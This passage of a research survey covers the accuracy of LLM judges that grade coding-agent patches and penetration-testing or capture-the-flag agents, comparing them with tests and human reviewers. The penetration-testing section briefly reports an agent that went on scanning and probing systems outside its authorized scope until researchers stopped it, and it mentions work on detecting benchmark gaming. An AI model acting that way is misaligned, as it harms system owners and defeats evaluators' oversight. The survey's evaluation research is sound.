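One possible reason is that widely solved issues tend to have simple fixes, so a wrong patch is easier to spot. On a hard issue, the judge may be unable to determine what a correct fix looks like. Li lists task difficulty, features of the patches and errors in the test labels as possible factors, but doesn't separate their effects.

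Strong agents mostly fail on hard issues, so this effect should raise their FPR further. Consistent with that, the correlation between an agent's resolve rate and its FPR is between 0.85 and 0.90 without matching by issue, slightly higher than the matched figures in the table. The effect also means that a judge's FPR measured in advance on easy issues would probably underestimate its FPR on hard ones.

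### Combining the three judges

As the previous section described, a majority vote among these judges did not make comparisons between agents more accurate. The error rates suggest that this is because two of the three judges accept most incorrect patches and usually outvote the third. If the three judges made mistakes independently at their median rates, a majority would accept 94% of correct patches and 61% of incorrect ones. The resulting Youden index would be about 0.33, lower than GPT-6 Sol's 0.38 on its own.

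Under the same assumption, requiring all three judges to accept a patch would cut the FPR to about 17%, but it would also reject almost 40% of correct patches. Real judges probably share many of their mistakes, so a unanimous vote would probably let more bad patches through than this.

Li also found that the judges' majority verdict and the average of their stated probabilities still depended on which agent had written the patch.

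### Limits of the study

The paper is a preprint, and Li is its only author. The code and study plan are in a private repository, so other researchers can't confirm that he fixed the predictions before seeing the data. GPT-6 Sol, one of the three judges, also helped substantially with the study's design, analysis and writing. The labels came from test runs rather than from GPT-6 Sol, which limits the room for bias, but independent checks would still be valuable.

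Every error rate above measures disagreement with the tests, which are sometimes wrong. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers to label without seeing the test results, but neither has supplied any labels yet. The judges' training data may also include some of the issues and their official fixes. If so, the judges would probably do worse on private code.

### Giving judges tests, a reference fix or the repository

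Li's judges had very little information. Other studies suggest that a reference fix and visible tests can help a capable judge accept fewer bad patches. Access to the repository helps less, unless the judge also has to trace how the code runs. Running new tests catches many bad patches, but it can also reject many good ones.

A judge can misjudge a patch even when it sees the tests. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus judge patches that one agent had written for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler issues. The judge saw the patch and one hidden test at a time and predicted whether the test would pass. A patch counted as a success if the judge predicted that it would pass every new test.

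The judge's F1 score on individual tests was 91.6%. F1 combines precision and true positive rate, and it doesn't count correctly predicted failures. About 85% of the tests passed, so a judge that always predicted a pass would have scored 91.9%. The judge identified only 8.3% of the failing tests. The researchers then counted low-confidence answers on longer tests as predicted failures, which raised that figure to 10.3%.

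Newer judges have done much better with similar material. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 patches by one agent, half of them correct. The judge had to decide whether a patch would produce the same test results as the official fix. In the simplest of four setups, it answered in a single call from the issue and the two patches. The second setup added the full contents of every file the patches changed. In the other two, the judge was an agent that could search the repository and read the tests but not run them.

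The paper gives overall accuracy for these versions, which doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. But at 93.0% accuracy, the judge made 14 mistakes, so it accepted at most 14 of the 100 incorrect patches.

| What the judge could do | Sonnet 4.5 accuracy | Opus 4.5 accuracy | Highest possible FPR for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% | 28% |
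| Also read the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% | 25% |
| Search the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% | 26% |
| Search the repository and fill in a reasoning template | 91.5% | 93.0% | 14% |

Even in the simplest version, Opus accepted no more than 28% of the incorrect patches, while the median false positive rates of Li's judges ranged from 40% to 66%. The official fix probably explains part of that gap, but the studies used different judges and patches, so how much it explains is unknown.

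Searching the repository alone raised accuracy over a single call by only 1 point for Opus and 4.5 points for Sonnet. The reasoning template added another 6 or 7 points. The template requires the judge to state what each patch changes, trace whether each test would pass, and point to specific code before concluding. With it, the judge took about twice as many steps.

In an example from Django, a web framework, two patches were meant to fix how the software prints two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. One called `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters, while the other calculated the two digits directly. The patches look equivalent, but the first one crashes because the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date rather than a number. Without the template, a judge concluded that the patches were equivalent. With it, the judge traced the call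 to that definition and found the problem.

The template reduced false acceptances less than its overall accuracy suggests. Ugare and Chandra also tested Opus on 170 pairs of patches chosen for their difficulty. Their percentages imply that 100 pairs had the same test results and 70 did not. With the template, the judge wrongly called 7 matching pairs different, down from 22. It wrongly called 12 differing pairs equivalent, the error that lets a bad patch through, down only from 15. The judge often missed a path through the code or one of the checks in a test.

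**Reading the repository.** Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a small model (9 billion parameters) to judge patches. The model receives the issue, the official fix and the patch, and writes a few questions, such as whether the patch could break other parts of the code. Separate agents search the repository for the answers without running any code. The model then uses their answers to score the patch.

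On patches from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. With no questions, Dockerless scored 78.3%, so the repository search added less than 3 points. Using more than four questions did not improve the result further. AUC measures how well a judge ranks patches, but the false positive rate also depends on the score an evaluator requires to accept a patch.

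A reference fix can also mislead a judge, because a correct patch may look different from it. Zeng and colleagues describe a patch for the plotting library matplotlib that passed its tests but was written differently from the official fix. An earlier trained judge scored it 0.035 out of 1, while Dockerless scored it 0.996 after checking how the change fitted into the surrounding code.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for agents that call software tools. It compared six judges with a program that had the correct sequence of tool calls. On the hardest requests, without seeing that sequence, each judge's agreement with the program was between 77% and 82% on a measure that gives partial credit. Showing the judges the correct sequence lowered overall agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that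 these two judges relied too heavily on it.

**Agent-written tests.** A judge that can execute code could write its own tests and run them on the patch. *SWEPatchTest (2026)* evaluates such tests on 619 tasks, using patches from various coding agents. The tests must accept other correct patches as well as the official fix, and reject incorrect ones. The configuration that was best at detecting incorrect patches caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its FPR was therefore about 11%, but a low FPR alone doesn't make a good grader, because a test can reject bad patches by being too strict. Its Youden index was about 0.39, almost the same as that of GPT-6 Sol in Li's study, which ran no code, though the match may be a coincidence because the tasks and patches were different.

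## Human reviewers, flawed tests and the quality of the reference labels

The error rates in the previous section compare a judge with a test suite. A disagreement between the two is a judge error only if the test result is right, and test suites make mistakes too. They also answer a narrower question than many evaluators have in mind. A grader can answer any of three questions about a patch:

- Do the tests pass? A script can answer this by running them.
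- Is the fix correct? It is if the patch solves the reported problem and breaks nothing else, whether or not a test checks for that.
- Would a maintainer merge it? Maintainers also care about how the code reads, where the change sits in the codebase and whether it touches anything it didn't need to.

The answers can differ for the same patch. If a patch silences an error report without removing the cause, the tests may pass even though the fix is wrong. If it solves the problem but uses a different function name from the one in the tests, the tests fail even though the fix is right. If it works but duplicates existing code, a maintainer may still reject it.

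Li's prompt to the judges covers all three questions, but the study compares their verdicts only with test results. If a judge followed the prompt and rejected a working patch because maintainers would have wanted a different solution, the study counts that as an error.

### How well human reviewers agree

Human review is the usual way to find out whether a fix is correct, but reviewers often disagree. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, using bugs that the company's sanitizers had found. These tools watch a program as it runs and report faults such as reads of uninitialised memory.

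In a pilot, three of the researchers each reviewed 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch made the failing test pass. Each rater wrote a rubric for each bug, based on the bug report and the official fix, and then marked the patches valid or invalid. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.31. They disagreed about the root cause of a bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and non-functional requirements, and they sometimes misread the code.

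Much of the disagreement came from the rubrics. When the raters marked the same patches again with a colleague's rubric, they agreed only moderately with their own earlier verdicts (Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). Two raters who used the same rubric agreed more closely (0.53 to 0.84). The three raters then agreed on a template and wrote a new rubric for each bug. Each rubric gave the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Three new raters who used these rubrics reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

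A shared rubric makes raters more consistent, but they can still be wrong. One sample rubric, for a variable that the program never initialised, requires the fix to set the value in the class definition. A patch that set the same value in every constructor would also remove the fault, but raters who followed the rubric would have to reject it.

### A judge with a human-checked rubric

The main study covered 115 patches for 48 bugs, and again every patch made the failing test pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug description and the official fix, and two people checked the draft. Gemini then judged each patch using the finished rubric. Three researchers independently marked the same patches with the same rubric, without seeing Gemini's verdicts, and settled any disagreements by discussion.

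Before the discussion, the raters agreed unanimously on 81 patches and disagreed on 34. The published rates imply the following counts:

| | All 115 patches | 81 unanimous | 34 disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid patches that the judge accepted (TPR) | 41 of 44 (93%) | 33 of 35 (94%) | 8 of 9 |
| Invalid patches that the judge accepted (FPR) | 22 of 71 (31%) | 8 of 46 (17%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Precision | 65% | 80% | 36% |
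| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The judge's kappa of 0.75 covers only the 81 unanimous patches, so it isn't comparable with 0.76, the average kappa between individual raters and the final human labels on all 115 patches. On the 81 unanimous patches, every rater matched the final label. Across all 115, the judge's kappa is 0.57, compared with the average of 0.76 for a human rater. The human figure benefits from the fact that each rater helped to set the final label.

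Of the judge's 22 false acceptances, 14 were on patches that the raters had disputed, so some of the final labels may be wrong. However, the raters rarely disputed whether the code worked. Of the 34 disputes, 15 arose because a rater had missed something in the rubric, 9 concerned unnecessary changes, 8 concerned unclear rubrics, and only 2 concerned whether the code was correct. "Valid" in this study is therefore closer to "a maintainer would merge it" than to "the fix works".

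Shi and colleagues also tested the judge with other material. These counts, which again follow from the published rates, cover all 115 patches:

| What the judge received | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric after human edits | 3 | 22 | 0.57 |
| Gemini's draft rubric | 15 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Draft rubric written without the template | 8 | 35 | 0.29 |
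| Official fix instead of a rubric | 7 | 29 | 0.39 |

The human edits helped the judge recognise good patches. False rejections fell from 15 to 3, while false acceptances rose slightly, from 19 to 22. This fits the edits themselves: reviewers changed 44 of 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, and in 10 they loosened requirements that only a patch much like the official fix could meet. The official fix alone was a poor substitute for an edited rubric (last row).

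The study involved one company, one repair agent and one judge model. The raters and rubric editors were all on the team that wrote the paper. Because the judge and the raters used the same rubric, the results mainly show how well the judge applies a written standard. They are weaker evidence of whether it could recognise a correct patch without one.

The researchers also ran the judge on all 504 patches from the repair agent that had passed the tests, and it rejected 219 (43.5%). In about 61% of the rejections, the judge cited a specific requirement in the rubric, such as a coding style or a way of managing memory, and some of those patches may well have fixed the bug. In about 27%, it said that the patch didn't address the root cause. The true share of invalid patches may be higher than 43.5%, since the human raters rejected 62% of the 115 patches they reviewed, while the judge rejected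 only 45% of the same patches.

### A patch judge in production at Meta

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that Meta used to filter patches from an agent that repairs failing tests in the company's code. Once a patch makes the failing test pass, the judge, which is built on a Llama coding model, decides whether engineers would find it acceptable. Its prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. Meta discards the patches the judge rejects and, after further automatic checks, sends the rest to a human reviewer.

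Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches to test the judge. The paper reports the column totals and the two counts in the "judge rejects" row, and the other counts are calculated by subtracting those two from the totals.

| | Engineers: acceptable | Engineers: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 46 | 115 | 161 |
| Judge rejects | 11 | 72 | 83 |
| Total | 57 | 187 | 244 |

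The judge accepted 81% of the patches that the engineers accepted (TPR) and 61% of those they rejected (FPR), which gives a Youden index of 0.19 and a kappa of 0.12. It agreed with the engineers on 48% of the patches, but would have agreed on 77% if it had rejected every patch.

The paper emphasises a precision of 0.867 on unacceptable patches, meaning that 72 of the 83 rejected patches were unacceptable. But engineers found 77% of all patches unacceptable, so random rejections would have been right 77% of the time. The paper's results table also appears to swap the two classes, so a reader could mistake 0.867 for the share of accepted patches that were good. That share was 46 out of 161, or 29%, compared with 23% before filtering.

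The filter can still be worth having. It spares reviewers 72 bad patches, though it also rejects 11 good ones, and Meta wanted above all to avoid wasting engineers' time. The same judge would be useless for estimating the share of acceptable patches, because its estimate would be 66% when the true share was 23%. A newer model would probably do better.

Between February and April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches for review. Engineers reviewed 80% of them and merged 25.5%. In a sample of 100 reviewer comments, 47 concerned a test that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. A few engineers wrote that they didn't know the code well enough to review the change. Merge decisions from everyday work are therefore a noisy label for correctness, because they depend on more than the quality of the patch.

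### What maintainers would merge

In a more controlled study, METR measured the gap between passing the tests and being merged. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, but not whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

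The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passed the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge its patches on 25%, the adjusted merge rate would be 25/0.68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below the test score instead of 35. In the study itself, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

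Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had accepted, which is a reason for caution about human labels in general. A judge can't be expected to match a single maintainer's verdict much more closely than that. The rate may be low partly because the maintainers were reviewing old issues and couldn't use their usual automated checks.

Some of the agent patches that maintainers rejected worked but had poor code quality. Others didn't solve the issue or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model, and GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Judging patches by maintainer review instead of tests can therefore change how two agents compare.

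METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 failed patches on 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. However, the sample was small and not random.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for such errors where they are most likely to be. The company took the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or the issue description of 59.4% of the 138 problems:

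- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. One issue asks pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that names the function differently crashes them.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A SymPy pull request fixed three problems with one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.
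- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Choosing problems this way works well for finding tests that reject correct patches but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones, because models appear to solve the problems with those tests. Li cites several earlier studies, including *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), showing that SWE-bench tests accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones.

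Flawed tests can also favour some agents over others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. A model trained on a project's later code can therefore pass a test that an equally capable model without that training would fail.

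After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

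| Review | Method | Tasks found broken |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with human supervision | Agents inspected the repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts; a researcher made the final decision | 200 (27.4% of 731) |
| Software engineers | Five engineers reviewed each task and escalated disagreements | 249 (34.1% of 731) |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two results. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to the total.

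The faults in SWE-bench Pro can lower or raise scores. Some tests are too strict, and some task descriptions omit requirements or mislead the model, so correct patches fail. Other tests check too little, so incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-based review found this fault in only 4.1%. A language model that audits tests may therefore be better at noticing overly strict tests than weak ones.

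A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still need another 8 to 14 percentage points from broken ones to reach that score. Those passes could come from weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

### How a wrong label becomes a judge error

In another invented example, an agent submits 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. The tests wrongly fail 6 of the correct patches and wrongly pass 4 of the incorrect ones.

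| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect patches | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

A perfect judge accepts all 60 correct patches and nothing else. Six of those patches wrongly failed the tests, so an evaluator who relies on the tests reports an FPR of 6/42, or 14%, for this judge. The judge also rejects four incorrect patches that wrongly passed the tests, which gives a reported FNR of 4/58, or 7%.

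For the same reason, an ordinary judge looks worse than it is. Suppose its true TPR is 0.90, its true FPR is 0.40, and its errors are independent of the tests' errors. It accepts about 50 of the 58 patches that passed the tests and 20 of the 42 that failed. Its measured TPR is 0.87 and its measured FPR is 0.47, so its measured Youden index is 0.39 instead of the true 0.50.

If the judge and the tests make the same mistakes, the judge looks more accurate than it is. A judge that read the tests and predicted every result correctly would have a measured Youden index of 1, even though it repeated all ten errors. Some judges in the previous section could see the tests. Their high accuracy shows that they can predict test results, which is useful only to the extent that the tests are right.

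Strict tests can also make a judge seem more lenient towards strong agents. Suppose the tests fail 10% of correct patches and catch every incorrect one. A weak agent gets 20 patches out of 100 right. The tests fail 2 of those along with the 80 incorrect patches, so a perfect judge has a measured FPR of 2/82, or 2%. A strong agent gets 80 right, and the tests fail 8 of those along with the 20 incorrect patches. The same perfect judge has a measured FPR of 8/28, or 29%. As agents improve, they produce fewer incorrect patches, so wrongly labelled patches make up a larger share of those that fail the tests.

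### A second opinion on 489 patches

The pattern in that last example resembles the capability gradient in Li's study, where all three judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents. To see whether wrong labels could explain the gradient, he used a review of 489 patches by GPT-5.5, which had access to the official fix and the tests. For each of the 35 agents, he randomly drew up to five failed patches that most judges had accepted and up to five passing patches that most had rejected. He added up to two failed and up to two passing patches on which the tests and all three judges agreed.

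| Test result | Judges' verdict | Patches reviewed | GPT-5.5 disputed the test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Majority accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Passed | Majority rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed | All rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed | All accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

For 18 of the 41 disputed failures, GPT-5.5 also flagged the tests as possibly requiring details the issue didn't specify. OpenAI's engineers had found the same fault in many SWE-bench Verified problems.

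These verdicts can't replace the test results as ground truth, because GPT-5.5 is also a language model and did not run the code. When it agrees with the judges that a patch is wrong even though the tests pass, it may have found a bug that the tests miss, or it may have misread the patch in the same way as the judges. Two of the three judges come from the same company as GPT-5.5, which makes shared mistakes more plausible. Seeing the official fix could also make GPT-5.5 too strict with patches that solve the problem differently.

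GPT-5.5 also used a different standard from the tests. It was told to call a patch correct if it fixed the issue and would fail only because the tests required unspecified details. Some of the disputes may therefore involve tests that ran as intended but were unsuitable for grading other people's solutions.

The percentages also don't measure the benchmark's error rate, because Li deliberately sampled many patches on which the judges and the tests disagreed. They do show roughly how many of the judges' apparent errors could be due to wrong labels. If GPT-5.5 were right every time, 77% of the sampled false acceptances would still be real errors by the judges, but only 51% of the sampled false rejections would be.

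The review found no sign that wrong labels had produced the capability gradient. Among failed patches that most judges had accepted, the share that GPT-5.5 disputed had almost no correlation with an agent's resolve rate (−0.003). Li also used the dispute rates to adjust each judge's FPR:

| Judge | Mean FPR before | Mean FPR after | Correlation with resolve rate before | Correlation with resolve rate after |
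|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.9% | 56.7% | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.6% | 56.6% | 0.848 | 0.814 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 36.7% | 34.3% | 0.899 | 0.888 |

The adjustment barely changed the gradient, but it relies on only five accepted failures per agent and on assumptions about the groups of patches that GPT-5.5 did not review. It also would not account for any label errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Stronger tests, or engineers who review the patches without seeing the test results, would be a better check.

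## Judging penetration-testing and capture-the-flag agents

Some questions about security tasks can be judged more reliably than code review, because an attack either works or it doesn't. A script can run narrow checks, such as comparing a submitted flag with the real one, feeding a program the input that supposedly crashes it, or running an old exploit against patched code.

| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
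|---|---|---|
| The submitted flag is correct | The agent obtained the secret | How it got the flag, how far a failed run progressed, whether the agent stayed in scope or was stealthy |
| The reported input crashes the program | The fault exists | How serious it is, whether the report explains the cause |
| The original exploit fails on the patched code | The patch blocks that exploit | Whether the patch removes the cause or adds a new weakness |

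The open questions matter a great deal in penetration testing, where a client authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. The client decides which systems are in scope, and an agent that reaches its goal by attacking anything else has done the job badly. In one of the hacking challenges run by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the target machine had shut down, but the agent kept running, scanned the local network and began probing systems outside its scope until the researchers stopped it. A flag check would have recorded that the flag was missing, but not that the agent had left its scope.

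He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and found that pass-or-fail measures still dominate the benchmarks. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that task success doesn't show whether an agent respected its permissions or used evidence faithfully. LLM judges could assess both, but this may be hard to do reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which uses a judge to tell genuine exploits from benchmark gaming, cites an earlier test in which the best model was right 74.42% of the time when checking 569 records of agent behaviour for safety risks.

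### A tree of yes-or-no criteria

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge for questions that a flag check cannot answer. The paper's penetration-testing agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, tried to gain administrator rights over part of a practice network of five Windows machines. It made an average of 138 tool calls per run.

Human experts broke down the requirements for a good penetration test into a tree of criteria in three categories: objectives, operational security (mainly stealth) and thoroughness. Each branch divides until it reaches leaves, which are criteria narrow enough to answer with yes or no. For example, a general requirement to respect the scope can become a leaf that requires the agent to leave one named machine alone.

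A leaf scores 1 or 0, and each branch scores the weighted average of the items below it. If a branch has two leaves with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent meets only the first, the branch scores 0.75. The judge doesn't see the weights, and they don't affect the accuracy figures below, which compare verdicts leaf by leaf.

The judge considers one leaf at a time. A full trajectory would be too long for some models, so the judge gets tools for viewing the agent's calls, searching their inputs and outputs, and saving notes. The experts' verdicts on the same trajectories served as the reference labels. The table shows 6 of the 13 judges.

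| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | F1, objectives | F1, operational security | F1, thoroughness | Cost per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 73% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
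| o3-mini | 47% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.34 | $0.13 |

Twelve of the 13 models scored higher than a judge that guessed at random, which had an F1 of 0.49. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, but it did poorly on operational security, where GPT-4.1 was much better. Most of the criteria concerned objectives, such as whether the agent had gained certain rights, and these are the closest to what a script could check. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the criteria for which evaluators least need a judge.

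The category scores are rough. Flash-Lite has an overall F1 of 0.72 but no more than 0.56 in any category. An F1 calculated from all the verdicts together should fall between the lowest and highest category scores, so the paper probably averages F1 differently in the two sets of results.

**How the judges went wrong.** One criterion put a particular user account off limits. Many open models, acting as judges, looked at a handful of tool calls, didn't see the account, and passed the agent without checking the other hundred or so. Stronger models searched the whole trajectory for the account's name. A judge has to check the entire record to establish that something never happened, so one that reads too little will tend to miss violations.

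Other errors came from the wording of the criteria. On a criterion against repeating scans unnecessarily, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent for scanning too little. A different criterion already covered that, so the agent lost credit twice. Some judges also misread security terms that the human graders understood. More specific wording fixed both problems and raised the F1 scores, although the gain may be smaller on trajectories that the researchers had not already studied.

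### What three trajectories can support

All of these results come from three trajectories that one agent produced in one network. Each judge graded each trajectory five times. The margins of error, such as ±0.05 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1, come from these repeated gradings, so they mostly measure how consistent a judge is on the same material, not how well it would do on other trajectories.

That uncertainty could be very large. If a judge's accuracy typically varied by 10 points from one trajectory to another, the 95% interval around its average accuracy on only three trajectories would extend about 25 points in each direction. Having many criteria per trajectory doesn't solve this problem, because one unusual run can affect the verdicts on several of them.

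Caldwell and colleagues treat the human labels as free of error because, they report, similarly skilled people never disagreed when they graded the same trajectory. Narrow criteria make agreement easier, and the experts had helped write these. Still, perfect agreement is rare in studies of human graders, and the paper doesn't give the number of experts or verdicts, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is.

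The study also found that cheap models could grade the work of a more expensive one. Kimi K2 came close to the best judge for $1.81 per trajectory. The researchers estimate that a human grader costs 115 times as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which implies about $94 for the human. They suggest that checking a penetration test may be easier than carrying one out.

The evidence for this is limited. Cheaper models aren't necessarily weaker, and Flash-Lite, the clearest example of a small judge, was wrong on 27% of verdicts. The study also used only one agent, so it couldn't test whether judges accept more failures from stronger agents, a pattern Li found with patches.

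### Comparing a run with an expert's solution

Writing a tree of criteria takes expert time, but many capture-the-flag challenges already have a write-up, in which somebody who solved the challenge explains how. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, built a judge called CTFJudge around these documents. One model turns the write-up into a list of steps and another does the same for the agent's trajectory. A third model compares the two lists and scores the agent from 0 to 1 on six factors:

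- understanding of the vulnerability
- thoroughness of reconnaissance, the initial search for information
- method of exploitation
- technical accuracy
- efficiency
- adaptability

The overall score, called the CTF Competency Index, is a weighted average of the six:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆

Here s is the score on a factor and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the researchers weighted all six factors equally.

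One of the 50 challenges, 1black0white, provides a text file of numbers that encode a QR code containing the flag. An agent running DeepSeek V3 worked out that the numbers formed an image and wrote a script to draw it. It tried two programs to read the QR code, but neither worked in its environment, and it gave up without getting the flag. It still scored 0.75 on each of the six factors.

Shao and colleagues blame the environment for the failure rather than the agent's reasoning. The score of 0.75 is reasonable if the evaluation is meant to measure how well the agent understood the problem, but misleading if it is meant to measure whether the agent can finish the job, since finding a way around a broken tool is part of the work.

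The identical scores are also suspicious. In the other two cases that the paper describes in detail, one agent scored 1.0 on every factor and the other scored 0 on every factor. A judge that made one overall assessment and reused it for all six factors would produce this pattern. However, across the whole benchmark, failed runs lost far more on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability than on reconnaissance, so the factors probably carry some separate information.

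The index can also rank agents differently from the flag count. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro had the higher average index. Shao and colleagues conclude that Flash worked less systematically. Pro may instead have scored higher because its runs were closer to the write-ups. The judge had only one write-up per challenge and could have marked down an agent that found a different valid solution.

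Human grades could help decide between these explanations, but the researchers didn't compare CTFJudge with human graders. Successful runs scored higher than failed ones, but this is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy because the trajectories it graded showed whether the agent had found the flag.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) scores captured flags separately from the stages of the attack. Its benchmark places 40 vulnerable web services in one environment. A script checks the flags, and a judge uses the write-up to mark each stage as covered, partly covered or not covered, with a short explanation. A person can check these marks more easily than a numerical score such as 0.75 for adaptability.

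### Checkpoints and summarised logs

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested their judge against people. Their benchmark, DeepRed, takes the checkpoints for each challenge from a public write-up, and an agent may use any tool to reach a checkpoint.

A summarising model condenses the log into a list of steps, and a judge then reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed. Every five steps, the agent adds a short reflection to the log about its current theory and plan. The summariser uses these reflections to preserve the reasons for the agent's actions, but they also make the agent's own account of its progress part of the evidence.

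For the human baseline, three models attempted each challenge twice, producing 60 traces. Four raters graded 30 traces each, so two people independently graded every trace. The raters did not know which model had produced a trace. Early traces often took several hours each to grade, while later ones took under an hour.

The raters agreed well, with a mean pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.819. Alpha is similar to kappa, but it can measure agreement across a whole group of raters who each graded only some of the items.

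The researchers then tried every combination of three summarisers and four judges. The table shows the mean kappa between each combination and the human raters.

| Judge | Summary by Gemini 3 Flash | Summary by GPT-4.1 Nano | Summary by Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.11 |

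The best combination reached an agreement of 0.72, not far below the 0.78 between humans. The two figures are comparable because both measure agreement between individual graders rather than with a consensus label.

The kappa of 0.72 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of 12 results on the same 60 traces. The order of the checkpoints may also raise every kappa in the study, including the human one. Agents usually pass early checkpoints and fail late ones, so a grader could beat chance by passing the early ones without reading the log. Kappa also doesn't show whether the best agent's score of 35% is too high or too low.

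The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, kappa was 0.72 with one summariser and −0.26 with Grok. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that poor summaries erase or distort the evidence. But missing evidence alone should push kappa towards zero, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance. Something more systematic must have gone wrong with the Grok summaries, possibly a processing fault.

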